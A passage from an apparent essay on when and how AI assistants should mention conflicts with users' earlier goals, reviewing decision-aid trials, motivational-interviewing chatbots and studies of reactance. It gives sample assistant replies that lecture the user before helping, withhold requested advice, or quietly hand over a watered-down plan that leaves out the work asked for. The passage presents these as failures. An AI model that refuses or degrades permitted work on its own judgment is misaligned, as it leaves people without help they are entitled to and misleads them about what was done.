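| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | High |
| Conflict from being unclear about values | 7.9 points lower | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
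| Regret | No significant difference | High |

A ratio of 1.75 means that if 40 in 100 patients made a choice that matched their informed values under usual care, 70 in 100 would do so with a decision aid. That is a large improvement, though the estimate comes from only 21 of the trials. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half. It is less clear why the aids had no effect on regret. Patients may come to accept whatever they chose, or researchers may have asked them too soon. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which values clarification reduced regret, but only after a year.

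The evidence for values clarification on its own is weaker. Witteman and colleagues reviewed trials of 43 explicit methods. Eleven of the trials reported how many people made choices that conflicted with their stated values, and the methods reduced that number by about 4 in every 100. Decisional conflict fell by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Multicriteria decision analysis did best at matching choices to values, but the measure is biased towards it, because the method shows people which option fits their answers and researchers then check whether they chose that option. Many of the trials also used hypothetical decisions.

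Open discussion, the method closest to a chat with an assistant, did not produce strong results in the review. A trial of 894 women making a real decision about treatment for heavy periods was more encouraging. Giving them information did not change what they chose, but adding an interview about their preferences reduced the number who had the more invasive treatment. Talking about values can therefore change decisions when information alone does not, at least with a trained interviewer.

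Cochrane's search for trials ended in March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results come from other kinds of decision aid. More recent work on language models addresses different questions. Cheng and colleagues, for example, tested less oracular answers but measured only preferences. *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* (2026) uses AI to play the patient so that medical students can practise. An assistant could ask better follow-up questions than a booklet, but it could also get the risks wrong, and much of the benefit in the Cochrane review was that people understood the risks correctly.

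### When a recommendation outweighs the person's own view

In *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021) tested how much a doctor's opinion affects what patients want. They showed 684 people, about half of them patients, a video of a doctor describing two treatments, and asked them to imagine being the patient. In some versions, the doctor mentioned having "very good experiences" with one treatment. Participants then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (that treatment) to 10 (the other).

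People's preferences averaged 5.3 when the doctor stayed neutral and 4.7 when the doctor expressed a preference. This small shift accounted for about 1% of the variation. But people who heard the doctor's preference did not report significantly less room to take part in the decision. If the same is true of assistants, users won't reliably notice when a passing remark has influenced them.

An outright recommendation can have a stronger effect. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites research in which patients followed a doctor's advice against their earlier preference, and sometimes chose a treatment that was less promising for them. In a prostate cancer study it describes, the doctor's recommendation influenced treatment more than the patient's preference did. The recommendation depended mainly on the patient's age and tissue results, not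 on the patient's attitudes.

A doctor's recommendation combines medical knowledge with a judgement about what is worth having. Following it is often sensible, since the doctor knows more medicine, but the patient usually hears only the conclusion and so can't tell whether they disagree with the value judgement behind it.

### When someone wants to be told

Some people don't want to deliberate and just want advice. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, pooled surveys of 7,169 patients and found that 62.2% wanted to decide together with their doctor, 32.4% wanted an active role and 5.5% a passive one. Few wanted a passive role, but patients who want to share a decision may also want to hear what the doctor thinks. Many users of AI assistants likewise want direction as well as help with their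 own reasoning. Patients who get no recommendation can also be less satisfied and more uncertain.

Asking for a recommendation is a choice about how to decide. An assistant that answers every such request with another question, to teach users to think for themselves, overrides that choice for their own good. Mulley and colleagues say that patients who ask for a recommendation should get one and shouldn't be made to feel inferior for asking. They advise the doctor to confirm what matters most to the patient, give the recommendation and then ask whether it feels right. A doctor who doesn't yet know the patient's priorities should say so and ask about them first.

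Suppose the late worker says, "Just tell me whether to take the job." The assistant could answer:

> "I'd take it only if they'll move the calls to mornings. I'm assuming evenings with your partner matter more to you than leading a team. If leading a team matters more, I'd accept it as it stands."

The worker can act on this recommendation without another round of questions. The assistant also states the value judgement behind its advice and what would reverse that advice, so the worker can correct the assumption without having to argue with the conclusion. The recommendation will probably still sway the worker. If the worker has time, the assistant can reduce this effect by asking which way they are leaning before it gives its own view.

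A smaller decision needs less discussion. If the worker asks at 11 p.m. which of two plans to use, the assistant can reply, "The full one, assuming they need the whole report by morning," and set out the first hour's work.

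## What happens when chatbots use motivational interviewing

Suppose the late worker turns down the promotion and firmly decides to stop work at nine, but keeps working later. The worker could try motivational interviewing (MI) with a chatbot instead of a counsellor. Researchers have built MI chatbots for smoking, drinking, diet and exercise, and their results give some idea of what a general assistant could gain by using MI.

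### How developers build them

The simplest way to build a motivational interviewing (MI) chatbot is to write a prompt, a set of standing instructions for an existing language model. MIBot, a chatbot for smokers, works this way, and *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood et al., 2025) includes its whole prompt. The first version was only a few sentences long. It told OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a skilled MI counsellor, help smokers resolve their ambivalence, and greet the client by name. Experienced MI clinicians then read practice conversations in which a researcher or a second copy of the model played the smoker. They found that the chatbot talked too much, guessed how much people smoked, brought up smoking before building any rapport, and moved to planning too early.

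The final prompt has an instruction for each of these faults. The model must keep its replies short ("Do not talk more than your client"), offer complex reflections and give no advice without permission. It must also avoid stock openings such as "It sounds like". Before planning, it should look for the usual signs of readiness, then summarise the conversation and ask permission to go on. If the client becomes defensive, it should go back to drawing out their reasons.

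A model can still fail to follow its instructions, so other copies of GPT-4o monitor the conversation. One of them, the moderator, checks each reply and triggers a new one if the reply might encourage self-harm or continued smoking. This check is sensible for smoking, but it builds the preferred outcome into the software. A similar moderator that kept a general assistant from encouraging night work would block "The promotion matters to you, so finishing tonight makes sense", even if that was true of the user.

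Developers can get more control over a chatbot's replies by having it choose a technique before it writes. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) describes a version of MIBot in which one model reads the conversation and picks from 14 options, such as an open question or a double-sided reflection, and another writes the reply. This version made 1.7 reflections per question, compared with 0.9 for the single-prompt version. But smokers rated its empathy at 36 out of 50, compared with 42 for the single-prompt version. An older MIBot built around five scripted questions also scored 36. Ali suspects that the replies became less natural because the writing model had to use the chosen technique even when another would have fitted better. Different smokers used the two versions at different times, so differences between the groups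 may also have affected the ratings.

Neither version keeps an organised record of what the client has said. Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, added one, called a dialogue state, which their system updates after every message. It sorts what the person says into goals, problems, experiences and plans. For the late worker, it might read:

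- **Goal:** stop work at nine.
- **Problem:** the boss sends changes in the evening.
- **Experience:** stopped at nine for two weeks in March.
- **Plan:** none yet.

The system finds the closest matches to the current moment among 524 examples from five counselling sessions and uses them to decide what to do next. Here it might ask what helped in March. The language model sometimes drops old entries from the record or adds duplicates, so ordinary code merges each update into the previous version.

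Zeng and Nakano had people discuss their eating habits with this system and with two chatbots that used only prompts. Users said this system did more to draw out their own ideas, even when they asked for advice. They also found it less responsive to what they said, less motivating and more likely to push the conversation in one direction. Zeng and Nakano count the first result as a success for MI, but a user who wanted advice and got another question might disagree.

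A developer can also train a model for the task. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, MIThinker, to write out what a counsellor might be thinking before each reply: what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, how much they trust the counsellor, and which technique fits. A larger model uses these notes to write the reply. Transcripts don't record counsellors' thoughts, so the researchers had a language model generate thoughts that would explain what the counsellors said. They kept the thoughts that helped GPT-4o get closer to the counsellor's actual reply, and had the model revise the rest. MI experts judged a sample of the resulting thoughts to be a little over 70% accurate.

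Yang and colleagues trained MIThinker to imitate about 24,000 of these thoughts, then rewarded it for covering every element, agreeing with the invented thoughts and reasoning coherently. They did not train it directly on MI scores, which they used only to test the finished system. The table compares good sessions by human counsellors with ways of using GPT-4o to counsel simulated clients.

| Counsellor | Reflections per question | Complex reflections (share of all reflections) | MI-consistent replies |
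|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MI prompt | 0.28 | 19% | 84% |
| Prompt to choose a strategy first | 0.32 | 75% | 92% |
| Several specialised modules | 0.76 | 79% | 96% |
| MIThinker's notes | 1.17 | 63% | 95% |
| Good human sessions | 1.28 | 51% | 82% |

With a basic prompt, the model produced too many questions and shallow reflections. Choosing a strategy first made the reflections deeper but barely changed the balance between reflections and questions. MIThinker improved both, using about a tenth of the computation of the system of modules.

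### How closely they follow the method

*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India. The study used 96 example conversations, in which a psychiatrist had rewritten the counsellor's lines to make them as good as possible, and transcripts of 34 real sessions with patients. At each turn, a model wrote the counsellor's next line. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist scored the results with the MITI, the standard code for rating motivational interviewing sessions, without being told who had written the lines.

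Eight of the ten models scored at least "fair" on all four MITI summary measures in the example conversations. The best three were then tested on the real sessions.

| Real sessions | Psychiatrist | Three best models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections (share of all reflections) | 39% | About 96% |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | More than 2.8 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7, although the ranking penalised long replies. Two other psychiatrists tried to distinguish the human-written example conversations from those written by two of the models, and were right only 56% of the time. They knew that AI had written two-thirds of the conversations, so they would have scored higher by always answering "AI".

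These results show that models can write good MI replies, but not that they can hold a good MI conversation. The clients' lines were fixed, so a patient who had answered a seven-word prompt from the psychiatrist gave the same answer after a model's 45-word reflection. A real patient might have said something else or stopped talking. The models also never saw their own earlier replies, so the results don't show whether they would move away from MI as a conversation went on. One of the two raters had written the human lines in the example conversations and might have recognised them. In those conversations, the psychiatrist also affirmed clients, sought collaboration and emphasised autonomy more often than any model did.

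The models outscored the psychiatrist most on the two reflection measures, which barely predicted change talk in the 2018 meta-analysis. A model that scores higher on them may therefore not be any better for the client.

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Mair, 2026) tested Aimi, a chatbot that runs Meta's Llama 3.3 70B through a fixed series of steps. Aimi identifies which of MI's four tasks the conversation has reached, plans a response with techniques suited to that task, and then writes the reply. Eighteen adults in Singapore each had text conversations of about 20 minutes with Aimi, with a human coach, and with a scripted chatbot that offered answers to click. The coach had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. One MI expert rated all the transcripts, and the table gives the median ratings.

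| Measure | Aimi | Human coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections (share of all reflections) | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| MI-consistent behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Client's change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Aimi did about as well as a beginner, and an overall rating of 4 means average competence. Even the script scored 100% for MI-consistent behaviour, so a perfect score on that measure is weak evidence of skill. The change talk is hard to interpret because Mair asked participants to play someone inactive, though two-thirds of them already met the exercise guidelines.

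In their comments, users liked how Aimi adapted to what they said, but many found its reflections repetitive. "The coach repeated my sentences all the time", one complained. Another asked for a suggestion and got one phrased as a question. Mair calls it a paradox that high scores for following MI go with a worse experience. Reflections may also be more tiresome in text than in speech, since users can see their own words just above. Correcting a model that asks too many questions can therefore produce one that paraphrases too much, and neither gives suggestions to users who want them.

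*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models pushed people to act while they were still deciding whether to change. The paper's own diet chatbot, CounselLLM, is meant to avoid this, but a sample reply shows how hard that is. A client says they want better breakfasts but struggle to find time and recipes. The reply praises their self-awareness and asks what small step they could take. This moves the conversation to planning before exploring why the client wants to change, and it doesn't provide a recipe either.

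Many developers test their chatbots on simulated clients because recruiting real clients is slow and expensive, and an untested chatbot could harm them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* that simulated clients tend to reveal their motives and worries too readily. A client who volunteers everything makes any counsellor look good at drawing people out. Whole-session scores also don't account for timing, so a question about next steps counts the same in the second minute as in the twentieth.

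Zhu and colleagues built a stricter simulated client from 83 profiles of smokers who had talked to MIBot. The client reveals at most one new motive or barrier per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about it. It ends the session if the counsellor presses for next steps too early three times. This simulation distinguished good motivational interviewing (MI) from bad better than a simpler one did. But the researchers programmed the client to refuse or argue for smoking whenever the counsellor departs from MI. A chatbot that succeeds with this client has followed MI's rules, but real smokers may not respond as those rules assume.

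The earlier research also involved few real clients. *New Doc on the Block*, Karve's 2025 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found 15 studies of AI systems delivering MI, published between 2018 and February 2025. Only four tested systems based on large language models, and most of the rest used rule-based chatbots. Thirteen reported that the systems were feasible or that users accepted them, but only six checked how well the systems followed MI. Three were randomised trials, and none measured behaviour over the long term.

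### Whether they change anything for users

Ali and colleagues tested MIBot on 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. Each person had one conversation with it, which typically lasted about 19 minutes. They rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, just after it and a week later.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | A week later |
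|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence in succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

People's confidence that they could quit rose by 1.7 points over the week. The researchers made confidence their main measure because it had predicted quitting in earlier studies. The importance people placed on quitting rose by about half a point, and the change in their readiness to quit was not statistically significant.

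The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the rise MIBot caused. The researchers chose people mainly for their low confidence, and people chosen for an unusually low score tend to score higher the next time even without help. The researchers also paid participants, some of whom may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Even the empathy score of 42 can look high or low depending on the comparison. Ali and colleagues compared it with an average of 46 for nurses and concluded that MIBot fell short of human professionals. In his thesis, Ali compared it with an average of 40 from a review of 64 studies and concluded that MIBot did better than human professionals.

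Ali also tracked how each smoker's talk changed during the conversation. Smokers who moved further from sustain talk towards change talk tended to gain more confidence over the week, with a correlation of 0.28 for the single-prompt version and 0.20 for the two-step version. Only the first correlation was statistically significant. As with the findings on human counsellors, this doesn't show that the shift in talk caused the gain in confidence.

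A chatbot that breaks MI's rules is a better comparison. In *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (2024), Linwei He describes an experiment that randomly assigned 229 smokers to an MI chatbot or a confrontational one. Confrontational counselling stresses the risks of smoking, challenges people who play them down and urges them to quit. Smokers rated the MI chatbot higher overall, mostly because they found it more engaging, empathetic and satisfying. Both groups reported a stronger intention to quit and more confidence afterwards, but the experiment found no extra benefit from MI for motivation to quit.

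This resembles the 1993 trial with problem drinkers, in which people resisted confrontation more but cut their drinking about as much either way. It also makes MIBot's results harder to attribute to MI, since people may feel more confident after any conversation about quitting. An earlier trial by Linwei He compared an MI chatbot with a neutral one. According to Karve's review, the MI version led to stronger intentions to quit, but the 2024 paper reports no significant difference between the two.

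The dietary study has a similar limit. Bak and colleagues designed CounselLLM for people who know their diet is unhealthy but are ambivalent about changing it. After talking to it, participants had stronger intentions to change their diet immediately, though their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same. This fits MI's aim of strengthening motivation rather than teaching facts, but stronger intentions don't show that participants went on to eat better.

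A longer study, *Bloom* (King, 2025), also found changes mainly in attitudes. For four weeks, 54 people used an exercise app, randomly assigned to have an AI coach or not. Those with the coach believed more strongly in the benefits of activity and enjoyed it more. *Bloom* suggests that language models may be better at shifting the mindsets that come before lasting change.

### What a chatbot adds to a list of questions

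A chatbot may help only because it gets people to think about what they want, which a sheet of paper could do too. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested this with 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States. The trial was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their main predictions and analyses in advance. Everyone set three career goals for the coming month. The researchers randomly assigned them to do so in one of three ways:

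- with Leon, a coach based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which asked about their background, what energised them and their priorities, then helped them write their goals;
- after at least 20 minutes with a written questionnaire on much the same topics;
- with no help.

Leon was a goal-setting coach, not an MI counsellor, but it drew out people's own priorities in a similar way. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis covers the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned for this follow-up.

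| Condition | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Leon | 3.45 |
| Questionnaire | 3.34 |
| No help | 3.02 |

People who talked to Leon reported significantly more progress than those who had no help, by a third of a standard deviation, but not significantly more than those who filled in the questionnaire. The questionnaire group did not report significantly more progress than the group with no help either, so the trial does not show how much reflecting on the questions helped by itself.

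Leon and the questionnaire differed most clearly in social accountability, the sense of having to answer to someone for what one does. People felt 0.43 standard deviations more of it after talking to Leon than after the questionnaire. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that people apply social habits even to software when it asks follow-up questions and expresses interest in their progress.

They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Compared with the questionnaire, Leon's effect through accountability was 0.15 points of progress (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31), and the remaining effect was close to zero. But Leon's overall advantage over the questionnaire was only 0.11 points and not significant. Compared with no help, Leon's overall effect was significant, but its effect through accountability was not. The paper's title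 is therefore too confident. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how accountable people felt, so conscientious people may have both felt more accountable and made more progress.

The trial also measured self-concordance, which is how far people pursue a goal because it fits their own interests and values rather than because of pressure. It did not differ between the groups, perhaps because everyone had chosen their own goals, which left little room for improvement. Still, Leon seems to have made people feel more accountable for their goals without increasing self-concordance. People who ask for help keeping a resolution may want to feel accountable, but that feeling is a form of pressure on someone who hasn't asked, and an assistant could accidentally create it by bringing up a remark the user made last month.

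### Users who came for something else

MIBot's prompt includes the statement that "the client has consented to the therapy session". This was true of the smokers in the study, who had signed up for a conversation about smoking, but it would be false for the late worker at 11 p.m. People in the other studies also knew the purpose of their conversations, whether they were discussing their diet, setting career goals or playing a part for Mair.

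By agreeing to take part, participants accepted the topic, welcomed personal questions and set aside enough time, which is much of what a counsellor has to establish early on. Conversations with Leon averaged 22 minutes and 49 messages. The study also probably attracted people who were already willing to think about changing, or at least willing to do so for pay. A chatbot that raises these people's confidence might only annoy someone with a deadline.

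Some of the software's features would also have the opposite effect in a general assistant. Aimi checks for messages that stray from the subject. If someone in an exercise session starts talking about stress at work, it acknowledges this and gently steers them back to exercise. But when a user asks a general assistant for help with a report, the report is the subject, so the same check would steer them away from a conversation about their evenings.

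The results apply more directly if the late worker opens a chat on a free Sunday afternoon and writes, "I keep working past nine and I want to stop. Can you help me think about it?" The assistant could then use a prompt much like MIBot's, as long as it also gives suggestions when asked. To find out whether this helps at 11 p.m., researchers would have to take people who had asked for something else and randomly assign them an assistant that either mentions their earlier goal or doesn't. Weeks later, they would need to check how the users had spent their evenings and whether they had welcomed the reminder.

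## Deciding whether and how to raise a conflict

An assistant needs a way to decide when to mention a conflict it suspects. Mentioning every one would soon annoy people, but always staying silent would leave out facts that users supplied themselves and might want. The assistant also needs to raise conflicts in a way that users can easily ignore.

### When to speak

Software designers faced this problem in the 1990s, when programs began offering help that nobody had requested. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described LookOut, a program that estimated from each email how likely the user was to want a meeting in their calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in the appointment without asking, depending on which had the highest expected value.

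The same reasoning gives a simple rule for raising a conflict. Let *p* be the probability that the user still holds the earlier goal and that the request conflicts with it. Let *b* be the benefit of a mention if so, and *c* its cost if not, mainly lost time and irritation. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of a mention is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is positive when *p*(*b* + *c*) is greater than *c*, so the assistant should speak when

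*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose, for the user who wants to work through the night, a welcome reminder does four times as much good as a needless one does harm. Then *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and the threshold is 20%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

In the earlier invented example, there was only a 10% chance that a user with a report due still held a strict rule against night work, and no other reading involved a conflict, so the decision rule favours silence. If there were no deadline, the request would also conflict with a resolution that allowed exceptions for deadlines. That would raise *p* to 25%, and the assistant should speak. With the report due, it should probably also speak if the user had said "No night work, even for deadlines, because it made me ill last winter". That statement rules out the reading with exceptions, which raises *p* from 10% to about 14%.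 The risk of illness also raises the stakes, and if that makes *b* 9, the threshold falls to 10%.

How much a mention burdens the user depends on how the assistant makes it. A question the user has to answer before getting the plan might count as a burden of 1, but a sentence after the plan might count as only 0.4. That would lower the original threshold from 20% to 9%, just low enough to justify mentioning even last month's bare remark. No assistant can reliably tell a 9% chance from a 10% one, so with a report due, a brief mention and silence are both reasonable.

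Stakes and reversibility matter more than such fine differences. The table adds a user who once said they wanted to sleep on big decisions.

| Request | *b* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a night's work | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Plan the last 40 minutes before a deadline | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Draft a resignation letter at 1 a.m. | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Send the letter at 1 a.m. | 19 | 1 | 5% |

A reminder gains the user little before they write a draft, because they can delete it in the morning, but they can't unsend the letter, so even a small chance that they would regret sending it justifies a question. Horvitz also expected the threshold to rise when someone is concentrating on another task and to fall when they are in a hurry and need the program's help more. But a reminder isn't the help a hurried user asked for, so here haste mostly makes it a greater burden.

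If the user very probably still prefers the earlier goal, the assistant may raise the conflict, but it shouldn't act on that goal by itself. LookOut could open a calendar unasked because it was easy to close. But an assistant that was 95% sure the user would rather sleep still shouldn't swap the all-night plan for a shorter one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which proposes a more detailed version of this calculation, likewise argues that an expected benefit, however large, must not outweigh a lack of authorisation.

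The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar threshold to decide when an assistant should offer help with coding, writing and daily life. By the paper's measure, 52% of the offers from GPT-4o, now an old model, were false alarms, compared with 23% from the paper's own system. But when the probabilities were poorly calibrated, a fixed threshold of 50% produced fewer false alarms than one calculated from costs (28% against 40%) and caught more of the cases where help was wanted (92% against 39%).

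Fu and colleagues estimate whether the user will accept an offer. This approach suits offers of help better than reminders, because people may resent a reminder but be glad of it the next day, or accept one out of politeness. *Proactive Service Agents* treats acceptance and engagement as observations to interpret, not as rewards to maximise.

### Who chooses the numbers

Whoever sets *b* and *c* can build paternalism into the formula while it still looks neutral. A developer who cares a great deal about sleep could set *b* at 99, which would lower the threshold to 1% and make the assistant question nearly every late request. Users would not see the value judgement behind those questions.

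The best reply is that users can set the values themselves. LookOut already let people enter their own utilities for each outcome or directly choose the thresholds for asking and acting. Few people could assign a number to the value of a reminder, but most could give standing instructions that serve the same purpose, such as "Check with me before I send anything angry" or "Never mention my sleep". People also differ in what they want, which a single threshold for everyone would ignore. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark built from real group chats, accepts several moments as suitable for an AI to speak and treats lasting disagreement between participants as meaningful rather than as error.

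This reply only partly answers the objection, because many users will never change the settings and will keep the developer's default. The default should at least base *b* on what the user has said about the goal. The assistant has reason to rate a reminder highly if the user said that night work made them ill, but not if they only made a passing remark, whatever the developer thinks about sleep.

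### How to raise it

Once the assistant has decided to speak, a short sequence keeps the cost of being wrong low:

1. Help with the request.
2. Name the earlier goal as the user put it.
3. Ask one question or offer one alternative.
4. Accept the answer.
5. Do not bring it up again.

The assistant should usually help before raising a conflict, so that the user doesn't have to discuss their habits to get a plan. If the user can't undo the action, such as sending a resignation letter, the assistant has to ask about the conflict first. It should describe the goal in the user's own words, such as "You wanted to stop working at night," because the user can check whether they said that. "You wanted a healthier lifestyle" would be the assistant's interpretation.

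Suppose the user writes at 11 p.m., "I have to send the client report at 8. Give me a plan to get it done tonight." The assistant could reply:

> "This gets the whole report finished by 4:30.
>
> 11:00 to 1:00: write the two missing sections.
> 1:00 to 1:15: take a break.
> 1:15 to 2:45: finish the tables and check the figures.
> 2:45 to 4:00: edit from start to finish.
> 4:00 to 4:30: write the summary and read everything once more.
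>
> Last month you said you wanted to stop working at night. If a two-page summary would do for the morning, I can give you a plan that ends at 12:30 instead."

The user answers, "No, they need all of it." The assistant writes, "Then I'd start with the missing sections. If you paste in your notes, I'll turn them into an outline." When the user comes back at 1:30 with a question about a table, the assistant answers it and doesn't mention the time. If the user had chosen the summary, the assistant would have planned it just as carefully and wouldn't have praised their self-control.

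The same conversation can fail through lecturing:

> "You're planning to work through the night again, even though you told me you wanted to stop. Lack of sleep harms your memory, mood and heart, and you should protect your evenings. Is this deadline really worth it? If you still want a plan after thinking about that, let me know."

Most of this is true, and the assistant may well be right about the evenings. But it hasn't given the user a plan yet, and it makes them defend themselves to get one. The word "again" turns a reminder into an accusation, and the assistant would welcome only one answer to its question about the deadline.

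It can also fail when the assistant quietly does the task badly:

> "You can tidy the tables from 11:00 to 11:45, then write the summary and check the formatting until 12:30. Then you're done and can get some sleep."

This is another watered-down plan that leaves out the two sections. It is friendlier than the lecture but much worse, because the user can at least reject a lecture.

### Why pressure can backfire

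Reactance is the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. They may assert that freedom by rejecting a message, and sometimes want the discouraged option more than before. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, a study of patronising language in nutrition advice, explains that people are likely to feel more threatened the more a speaker seems to want to correct them. People also often find "you must" and "you have to" more threatening than "you could" or "consider", according to *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ donation campaigns.

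Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with chatbots in a situation close to the late worker's. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine having made a resolution, for example about diet, sleep or money, and then to tell a chatbot they intended to break it. Some scenarios concerned society, such as saving water. One chatbot was direct and told people what they should and should not do. Another was polite and used phrases such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered...". A third expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself. People rated the replies from 1 to 7.

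| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot provoked less anger and was more persuasive, so gentler wording doesn't appear to reduce influence. Participants found it duller, but that hardly matters for a one-sentence reminder. The differences are clear, though even the direct chatbot made few people angry, and even the polite one scored below the middle of the scale for persuasiveness. The resolutions were also imaginary, and someone who is tired and behind on a real report might react more strongly to both chatbots.

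Cox and colleagues also cite research in which people found a direct request less threatening when the speaker added that they were free to refuse. People were more likely to comply with this version than with either a plain direct request or a polite one. Writing "It's your call" can therefore make an assistant more persuasive, so the phrase alone doesn't make it neutral. That is a good reason to use the phrase only when the assistant will accept either answer.

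### Advice that nobody asked for

Unrequested advice may bother users even when it is worded politely. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague. Some read that they had requested the help and others that the helper had volunteered it. Unrequested help made people feel less competent and independent, which the researchers call self-threat. It increased self-threat by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it came from ChatGPT and by 0.8 when it came from a colleague. The increase was smaller for ChatGPT partly because people found its help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had requested it.

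In a second experiment with 571 workers, an AI tool either offered to help and waited for agreement, or drafted the presentation without asking. Both raised self-threat compared with help that people had requested, and the difference between them was not significant. Asking permission first, as in motivational interviewing, still lets the user say no, but it may help an assistant less than supporters of the practice hope because the question can imply that the user needs help.

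These situations were also imagined, and offering to do someone's work is different from doing what they asked and then reminding them of their own words. Users might find a reminder less insulting because it doesn't imply doubt about their skill, or more insulting because it implies doubt about their willpower. The results are a reason to set *c* above zero even for a courteous mention. Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how much initiative a system takes, postpone its suggestions and undo its changes.

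### Whether reflective questions help

Even if a single question can help, the evidence for having an assistant ask several is mixed. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies how people make decisions, ran an online experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports how they answered questions designed to trigger four well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could consult a model based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to message it at least once before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but its model was instructed to help people reach their own conclusions by asking open questions, such as "What feels like the most important part of this problem to you?"

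The table shows how strongly an irrelevant detail shifted people's choices, in percentage points, so lower numbers are better.

| Bias | No AI | Required to use AI | Required to use reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: keeping a worse booking because of money already spent | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: abandoning the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy: avoiding the cheap option after seeing an inferior expensive one | 10 | 30 | 17 |

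Ordinary AI advice greatly reduced the first two biases and made the third worse, apparently because the model identified the decoy and then recommended the option it was meant to promote. The advice also reduced anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The reflective model did not significantly reduce any of the four. Its one clear effect was on a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five from a train. The gap between people's approval of diverting the train towards the one person and their approval of pushing a man in front of it fell from 71 to 56 points, perhaps because people noticed that the cases are similar.

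Neither kind of AI improved people's answers to similar questions once they no longer had access to it. BIT warns that the results could weaken or reverse, because only 65% of the reflective group finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without AI. Most of these questions have a better answer that a model can simply give, whereas the late worker's question depends on what they value. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against withholding facts than against asking about values.

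A study of real decisions gives more support for asking questions, though only well-chosen ones. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) recruited 128 people facing choices such as whether to leave a job, buy a home or have a child. Each person first wrote down their thoughts alone and then talked to one of two chatbots for at least ten turns. The adaptive chatbot sorted their thoughts into feelings and values, outside facts and past experience, and tracked how fully they had developed each one. It then asked about whatever they had neglected or barely explained. The other chatbot had the same language model and aims, but only a written prompt to guide it.

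Of those who used the adaptive chatbot, 72% agreed that its questions helped them bring together "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of those who used the prompted one. Both were equally good at helping people elaborate on their thoughts. The prompted chatbot moved everyone towards analytical language, including people who had begun by writing mostly about feelings. It did so despite instructions to ask neutral questions, so a developer can't make questions neutral just by telling a chatbot to ask them. Asking the person working late to list the consequences of missing the deadline might similarly draw attention away from how much they miss their partner.

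Ten participants across the two groups complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said that they had expected advice. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting people switch between reflection and advice, but caution that early advice can weaken a person's control over an important decision. They measured language and opinions, not whether anyone decided better. For now, the evidence supports asking a series of questions when someone has come to think a decision through, but not when they have come for a plan.

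### What an assistant owes its users

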